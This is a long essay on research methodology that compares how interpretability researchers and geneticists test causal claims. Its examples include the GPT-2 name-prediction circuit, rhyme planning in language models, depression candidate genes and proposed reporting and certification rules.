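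In 2023, Mostafavi, Spence and colleagues offered another explanation, that natural selection keeps variants with large effects on important genes rare. Expression studies therefore mostly detect variants near genes that matter less, while GWAS hits tend to be near the important ones. If this explanation is right, a lack of overlap is only weak evidence that a GWAS variant doesn't act through expression. The CRISPRi screen in T cells fits both accounts, because expression associations there were accurate but scarce.

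### The name-prediction circuit since 2022

The language-model claim with the longest record concerns the Mary-and-John task, which researchers call indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed that GPT-2 Small finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other. They assigned these steps to 26 attention heads. They introduced path patching to test individual links. This method replaces a head's signal only along a chosen route, which separates direct effects from indirect ones.

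| Proposed step | Test in 2022 | Left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early heads detect the repeated "John" and pass on its position | Altering the position signal had at least 88% of the effect of patching the next group of heads | How the heads compute the position |
| Inhibition heads steer the name-copying heads away from "John" | Patching this route moved attention back towards "John" | Why the inhibition heads attend where they do |
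| Name-copying heads output "Mary" | Over 95% of names they read reached their top five outputs, against under 20% for an average head | Why other heads take over when these are gone |
| MLPs | None for individual roles | Removing all but the first destroyed the ability |

The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name, but Wang and colleagues also reported a serious failure on their completeness test. In the worst case they found, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09 logits, nearly as much as the intact model's preference for the right name, which was 3.56 logits. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful and had a similar worst case.

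Later work corrected some details. The 2022 paper suggested that two heads that lower the right name's score might help the model hedge, but *Copy Suppression* later found that they lower the score of whichever name the model is about to predict. The 2022 paper also suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout. Other researchers showed that the 87% figure depends on the ablation method and that the circuit is not unique.

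The latest correction comes from *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-2 Small on 26,000 new sentences. The model got 225 of them wrong. The published circuit agreed with the model on 99.3% of the sentences the model got right but on only 14.2% of those it got wrong. Average scores hide this gap because errors are so rare. A program that always gave the right name would explain none of the model's errors but would still agree with the model on 99.1% of all the sentences.

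Close calls could account for some of the gap, since a small inaccuracy in the circuit can flip an answer when the model scores two names almost equally. But in the broader set of tests, the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equally small margins. They then searched for omitted heads to restore at particular word positions. Adding 63 of them raised agreement on errors to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers only to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reached 17–41% agreement on errors, so part of the gain comes from having a bigger circuit. Overall agreement barely changed, because the circuit gained agreement on 137 errors and lost it on 106 correct answers, so they recommend reporting the two groups separately.

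The restored heads also revealed that the object John gives affects which name the model chooses, an influence missing from the 2022 account. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information about the object inside the extended circuit with the corresponding information for "snack", which restored the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they held the inhibition heads at their earlier outputs, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore seems to act largely through heads already in the circuit.

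### Planned rhymes in a production model

The 2022 team worked out its circuit by hand in a small model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then selling to the public. They used attribution graphs, a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features stand in for the model's MLPs. This one had 30 million features.
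2. Run a prompt through the resulting replacement model, copying the attention patterns from the original and adding correction terms wherever the two differ.
3. Trace back from the output to find which features raised which others, and remove the minor ones.
4. Group similar features by hand, and test the resulting story by changing those features in the original model.

In one case, the model completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line about a "starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model did not simply improvise the rhyme when it reached the last word.

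When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. Steering towards "green" worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "green" and "rabbit", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The suppression result is better evidence that the model normally uses these features. The injections show that the model can build a line towards a supplied word, even one that does not rhyme.

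They also report the method's limits. It gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are a biased sample of these successes, and even in those cases the method captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Some of the checks on internal features could not have failed, because the procedure fixes activations in the earlier layers at values that agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

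Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the experiment from start to finish, because neither the model nor the transcoder is public. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds that the original study does not document how strong the steering was. Outside researchers can still look for the same mechanism in open models.

### Recurrence across models

Recurrence is the closest thing networks have to evolutionary conservation. The table combines the results for rhymes.

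| Model | Sign of the coming rhyme at the line break | Does intervening there change the rhyme? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | In about half of poems | Yes |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes, in up to 63% of lines |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost never |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Little | No |
| Four models with 0.6–2.6 billion parameters | No | No |

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) showed that a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, and its 63% rate comes from just five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval of 48–78%. The other two models continued to rely on the last word of the first line. In those two, the rhyme information at the line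 break was present but had no visible effect, like much of the biochemical activity ENCODE recorded.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports the contrast between Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Jacopin tested the four smallest models. Copying the whole line-break activation changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying. An ineffective intervention does not explain the null result, because when Jacopin injected a word's feature at the line break, that word nearly always became the first word of the new line, but the rhyme stayed the same. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition rather than a refutation because the models are far smaller than Claude.

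Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, apply a stricter definition of planning, in which a planned word must cause its own later appearance and shape the words before it. The largest Qwen-3 model they tested met this standard over short distances. For example, a feature for "accountant" made it write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but did not shape the line to reach it. Ameisen also worked on the Claude study, so this is not a fully independent check.

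Findings on the name-prediction task hold up better across models, at least at an abstract level. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) searched six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 32B, for small sets of directions responsible for the task. A set at the last word was enough to produce the answer, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact. Adding a second set at the repeated name gave 16–143 directions in total. Keeping only these preserved the behaviour, and removing them brought performance close to chance. Schiffman also fitted a linear map from the repeated name to the last word. A map fitted to another model predicted 60% of the change at the last word after a swap at the repeated name, compared with 77% for the model's own map and about zero when the models were matched up at random.

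This supports a shared computation, but not shared attention heads. Schiffman compares it to system drift in evolution, where the wiring of a gene network changes while its function stays the same. The *BCL11A* enhancer seems similar, since the mouse and human enhancers have the same role but different crucial DNA letters.

Recurrence across models is a weak substitute for conservation across species. DNA that does nothing accumulates mutations, so a sequence that has survived for tens of millions of years probably matters. Training does not remove unused parts of a model as reliably. Models that learn from similar text may all represent the same thing even if few of them use it, as with the rhymes. Training can even add directions that the task doesn't need. Schiffman trained small transformers on addition that wraps around like a clock, and kept applying the usual penalty on large weights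 after they had learned the task. The number of directions involved grew from about 15 to 50, although the number needed to do the task stayed about the same. Recurrence is better evidence when the causal effect recurs, and best when the models also differ in training data and design. A lack of recurrence proves little about a particular model, just as a sequence found only in primates can still be essential in humans.

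### Predicting new behaviour

In interpretability, the counterpart of a treatment that works is a prediction about how a model will behave on new inputs. Wang and colleagues predicted in 2022 that if GPT-2 Small rules out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

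The prediction was correct, but it is weak evidence that the 26 heads are responsible. The same prediction follows from any account in which the model avoids repeated names, whichever components produce that behavior. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes them. The *BCL11A* treatment has a milder form of this weakness, since it works without a full account of how the protein silences its targets. But its designers chose a particular stretch of DNA because of the mechanism, and patients would not have improved if that stretch had been irrelevant.

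A comparable test for a network would use the proposed mechanism to choose a specific edit, predict which new errors the edit should fix and which answers it should leave alone, and check both predictions. Zhang and colleagues' work on the model's errors partly meets this standard. They measured the extended circuit on sentences they had not used to build it, and it reproduced particular wrong answers, which are harder to match by accident than right ones. However, they do not know which property of the object matters, so they cannot yet predict which new objects will lead the model to the wrong name.

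## Audits of published claims and rules for reporting them

An audit examines many published claims together. Some audits retest the claims on new data and count how many hold up. Others record what researchers tested and disclosed, as Zhou, Huang and Li did for explanations of genomic models. An audit of disclosure can reveal poor testing or reporting practices, but it cannot show which claims are false. Geneticists have retested the claims in a large literature and found that few held up. Interpretability researchers have mostly audited disclosure, apart from small retests such as the one Shi and colleagues ran on six circuits.

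### Candidate genes for depression

Before GWAS, psychiatric geneticists picked genes on biological grounds and tested a few variants in each. For depression, they favoured *SLC6A4*, the serotonin transporter gene. Its promoter contains a variant called 5-HTTLPR, which has a short and a long version and was easy to measure. Early studies linked the variant to depression, but replications were inconsistent. In the early 2000s, Caspi and colleagues proposed that its effect depends on stress, and reported that stressful events were more strongly associated with depression in people with the short version. By 2018, more than 8,000 publications had cited their paper.

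By 2013, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for association with depression, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. It lists meta-analyses of 26 genes. Seven of these genes were significant at the 0.05 level, while chance alone would produce one or two. But biases in the original studies carry over into a meta-analysis. In a review of 103 studies of interactions between genes and environment, 96% of the new findings were significant, compared with 27% of the replication attempts. The failed replications also had larger samples than the successful ones.

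The studies in that review had a median of 345 participants. The strongest signal in a later GWAS of depression raises the odds of the illness by only about 4%, and a study needs about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it at P < 0.05. With 345 people, the chance is about 6%, close to the 5% chance of a positive result when there is no effect. A positive result from such a study is therefore almost no evidence of a real effect. Detecting interactions usually requires even more people.

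In 2019, Border and colleagues retested the 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten depression papers. They registered their main analysis plan in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. Sixteen of the genes had one variant that most studies had focused on. For each of these variants, the team ran eight tests of direct association with depression and 32 tests of whether adversity, such as childhood trauma, changed its effect. Their significance threshold was 0.05 divided by 16, or about 0.003, which is lenient because it does not correct for the number of tests per variant.

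Only one of the 128 direct tests passed, for a variant in the gene *COMT* that changed a symptom score by less than 2% per copy. Chance alone would produce 0.4 such results on average. None of the 512 interaction tests passed. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

Border and colleagues answered the objection from supporters of candidate genes that large studies miss real effects because they measure depression and stress badly. Even with these crude measures, they found that childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by 66%. In simulations where a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses and half of the traumatic exposures, the study still had almost 100% power to detect an effect large enough for the early studies to find. The team also used UK Biobank to test the top 16 hits from a GWAS at the same lenient threshold. Three replicated,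 within the expected range of two to seven for such small effects.

The retest cannot rule out effects far smaller than those originally claimed, and it does not show that serotonin is irrelevant to depression. A candidate gene can be involved in a disorder even if the evidence originally offered for it was wrong. *How genome-wide association studies (GWAS) made traditional candidate gene studies obsolete* (Duncan, Ostacher and Ballon, 2019) gives the example of *DRD2*, whose protein is a target of all effective drugs for psychosis. A large GWAS found that variants near *DRD2* are associated with schizophrenia, but the variant that candidate-gene researchers had usually studied is not.

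Some researchers still study these genes. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, weighs claims that a single variant changes how exercise affects depression, but considers a large and consistent effect unlikely.

### What geneticists changed

The reforms began well before that retest. In *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, the NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies (2007) called replication essential and set out criteria for it. A replication should use independent data, the same or a very similar trait, and the same variant or a nearly perfect proxy for it, and it should find an effect in the same direction and of similar size.

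These criteria address the problem of loosely defined replication. After a report that the gene *DTNBP1* was associated with schizophrenia, other teams claimed to confirm it but found different risk alleles. If any association near the gene counts as confirmation, there are many ways to get one by chance.

The working group also asked researchers to report their statistical power, correct for every test they ran, publish failed replications and make their data available. Researchers who wanted a more lenient threshold for variants they considered plausible had to declare it before the analysis, because it is easy to construct a plausible story afterwards. Border and colleagues benefited from data sharing, since much of their evidence came from a consortium's existing summary results. Also in 2007, Ioannidis, Boffetta and colleagues proposed in *Assessment of cumulative evidence on genetic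 associations* that each association be graded strong, moderate or weak by its amount of evidence, extent of replication and protection from bias.

The working group declined to set one significance threshold for all circumstances, but 5 × 10⁻⁸ became the international standard anyway. Duncan and colleagues show how the P value of a real association fell as samples grew. The strongest common-variant association with schizophrenia only just met the threshold in 2009, with P = 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ in about 7,000 people. P fell to 2.2 × 10⁻¹² in about 52,000 people in 2011 and 3.5 × 10⁻³¹ in about 150,000 in 2014. These are not three independent replications, because large consortia usually add new participants to old ones, but a chance finding would tend to weaken as the sample grew.

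A strict threshold would have achieved little without the larger samples, because in studies of 345 people it would have removed nearly all the false findings but left almost no true ones.

### Claiming that a variant causes disease

Sequencing created a similar problem for rare diseases. Every healthy person carries many rare variants that disrupt proteins, so a researcher who sequences a patient will nearly always find one that could plausibly explain the disease. *Guidelines for investigating causality of sequence variants in human disease* (MacArthur, Manolio and colleagues, 2014) cites an analysis of 406 published disease mutations, which found that more than a quarter were common in the population or lacked direct evidence of harm. The guidelines cover rare variants with fairly large effects, not the common variants that a GWAS detects.

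MacArthur and colleagues put statistical evidence from human genetics first and treat experiments as supplementary. They call a variant "damaging" if it alters a gene's normal level or function, and "pathogenic" if it contributes to disease. An experiment can show that a variant is damaging, but even strong evidence of that is not enough to implicate it in a patient's disease, because the gene may be unrelated to the disease.

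They also ask how often the same evidence would arise by chance. Four studies of autism, covering 945 families, found four new mutations in the gene *TTN*, present in the affected children but not inherited from their parents. This is weak evidence of a link to autism, because *TTN* has the longest coding sequence of any human gene and therefore collects many mutations. The expected number was 1.96, and the probability of seeing four or more was 0.14. By contrast, the first sequencing study of Kabuki syndrome, a rare developmental disorder, found mutations disabling the gene *MLL2* in seven of ten patients. The probability of that by chance was about 2 × 10⁻²⁸.

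Experiments need the same comparison. Suppose a gene is a candidate for short stature, and mice without it are small. More than 30% of all knockout strains are small, so even if removing any true stature gene made mice small, the result would raise the candidate's odds only about threefold. The guidelines also recommend running assays on variants known to be harmless, to find out how often the assay flags them.

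A gene counts as confidently implicated in a disease only when several unrelated patients with similar symptoms have convincing variants in it. For the rarest diseases, finding enough patients may be impossible. MacArthur and colleagues would still publish suggestive findings in such cases, as long as the researchers state how confident they are and report the evidence for and against the claim.

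### An audit of identification assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited interpretability papers to check whether researchers state the assumptions under which their experiments support their causal claims. They distinguish stating assumptions from validation, meaning a measurement that agrees with the claim.

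Activation patching shows the difference. Suppose that patching a name-copying head changes the model's answer from "Mary" to "Anna". The size of the change is a validation metric. To conclude that the model normally gets the name through this head, the researcher needs further assumptions. Lin and Liu list three:

- The components under test account for all the causal pathways.
- The patch does not activate a pathway that is normally dormant.
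- The score reflects the behaviour in question.

If the second assumption fails, the claim can be false even though the score is just as good, as in the toy network that Makelov and colleagues built. The experiment alone is enough to support the weaker claim that this patch changes this answer.

Lin and Liu first chose ten papers covering several kinds of method, including the 2022 name-prediction study and the paper by Makelov and colleagues. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation metric as causal support without distinguishing it from identification, and three did so in part. The other two, which did make the distinction, were both critiques of other methods.

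Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers independently. Again, neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions. This is weak evidence that the papers lacked one, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract doesn't show whether the paper has such a section. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all in 57% of cases, compared with about 42% expected by chance. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements.

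Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, because clear statements of assumptions would be easy to code. The low agreement could equally mean that the coding rules were vague. Lin and Liu also acknowledge that they chose the first ten papers deliberately and used only one coder, so the counts are not estimates of how common the problem is.

The audit also measures how papers disclose information better than what they disclose. Lin and Liu record no test in the name-prediction study that could have falsified its assumptions, but in that study Wang, Variengien and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported a serious failure. The information was already in the paper, though a numbered list of assumptions would have made the failure easier to connect to the causal claim.

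Lin and Liu propose a rule with five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each.
4. For each core assumption, run a test, measure how much the conclusion depends on it, or state what finding would count against it.
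5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu model their rule on econometrics, where researchers routinely state such assumptions and argue about them. They do not claim that this practice settled the arguments. Their rule applies only to papers that use causal language, so a researcher could avoid it by describing the same experiment in neutral terms and leaving readers to draw the causal conclusion.

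### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, start from the claim itself. They use a ladder of three kinds of causal question, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and argue that evidence from one rung cannot establish a claim on a higher one. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

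| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal is predictable from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works on new attacks |
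| Counterfactual | Would a particular change have made the model refuse this prompt? | The change would have worked on this prompt | Whether it would work on others |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 papers. Roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. For example, researchers who had patched activations wrote of "the" circuit for a behaviour, although patching cannot rule out a second circuit. The result depends on how one reads ordinary verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues present it as a problem with the field's vocabulary, not as proof that the findings are unreliable.

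They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a single activation, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with that activation changed. They also raise the harder problem of deciding what to hold fixed. For instance, removing the name-copying heads from GPT-2 Small does little damage unless researchers also hold the backup heads at their original values. Both experiments answer a counterfactual question about the name-copying heads, but they give different answers about whether the model needed them.

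Even when a claim is on the right rung, several mechanisms may fit the same intervention results. Lin and Liu want researchers to disclose this ambiguity.

### Statistical guarantees for intervention tests

Other proposals from 2026 deal with sampling error. Researchers often watch a score while an experiment runs and stop when it looks convincing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they fixed the number of tests in advance, so checking repeatedly raises the error rate above 5%.

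Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, first requires researchers to define the score as an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions. If each test gives a score between 0 and 1, the number of tests needed to estimate the average to within ε, with error probability δ, is at most

n = ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this gives 738 tests. Asiaee then uses confidence sequences, which are wider intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The simplest version needs about 4,200 tests for the same margin. A version that adapts to the variability of the scores reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

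The method also lets researchers focus on interventions that seem likely to break the explanation. They weight each result by how often the original plan would have chosen that intervention, divided by how often the new plan chose it, so the average still describes the original set of interventions. A high score on one set does not guarantee a high score on another. For example, an explanation may score well when each test swaps about 10% of its variables between two inputs but poorly when each test swaps half of them.

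*Certified Circuits* offers a guarantee against small edits to the set of prompts. It runs the search on many versions of the dataset, each with random examples deleted. Because it reuses earlier computations, searching 1,000 versions takes about 2.4 times as long as a single search. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses mathematical verification to cover continuous ranges of inputs and patched values rather than just a sample of them. *Certified Circuits* notes that this kind of exact verification is limited to small models.

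None of these guarantees solves the identification problem. Two different circuits could both be certified as having high fidelity, and more tests would only make each certificate more precise.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends randomizing the model's weights or the labels and repeating the analysis, a check closer to the null expectation in genetics. If the analysis still produces the same explanation, the explanation fails the check because it does not depend on what the model learned. The paper also recommends that researchers publish their thresholds, datasets, code and exact interventions in a form that lets an auditor recompute the statistics. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) comes closer to a retest than an audit of disclosure does, because it evaluates interpretability research by running the code and checking whether the results replicate and generalize.

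### Do strict rules slow exploration?

Interpretability is a young field, and many useful findings begin as loose observations. Some researchers also consider it engineering, and would judge a method by whether it works on a well-chosen task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task predicts success elsewhere only if it rules out explanations under which the method would work on the first task but fail on the next. That reply matters little to someone who needs a steering vector for one application and can test it there. It matters more when a company relies on the vector to prevent harm in situations nobody has tested.

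Genetics suggests that strict rules and open-ended searches can coexist. A GWAS starts without any hypothesis about which variants matter, but geneticists are strict about what they claim from the hits. An interpretability researcher could likewise search every latent in an SAE, correct for the number searched, and publish the results as candidates. The researcher would claim a mechanism only after running interventions with the kinds of controls that CRISPR screens use. Replication is also easier for many claims about networks, because it requires running new prompts, whereas in genetics it may require recruiting thousands of people.

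The history does not show which reform helped most, because thresholds, sample sizes, replication and data sharing all changed within a few years. Geneticists also did not improve their field by adding a section on identification assumptions, so the case for requiring one rests on logic and on the example of econometrics.

Calling something a candidate does not by itself prevent overconfidence. Researchers kept calling *SLC6A4* a "candidate gene" even while many of them treated its role in depression as established. The label would have been more useful alongside the number of variants tested, the power of each study and the failed replications.
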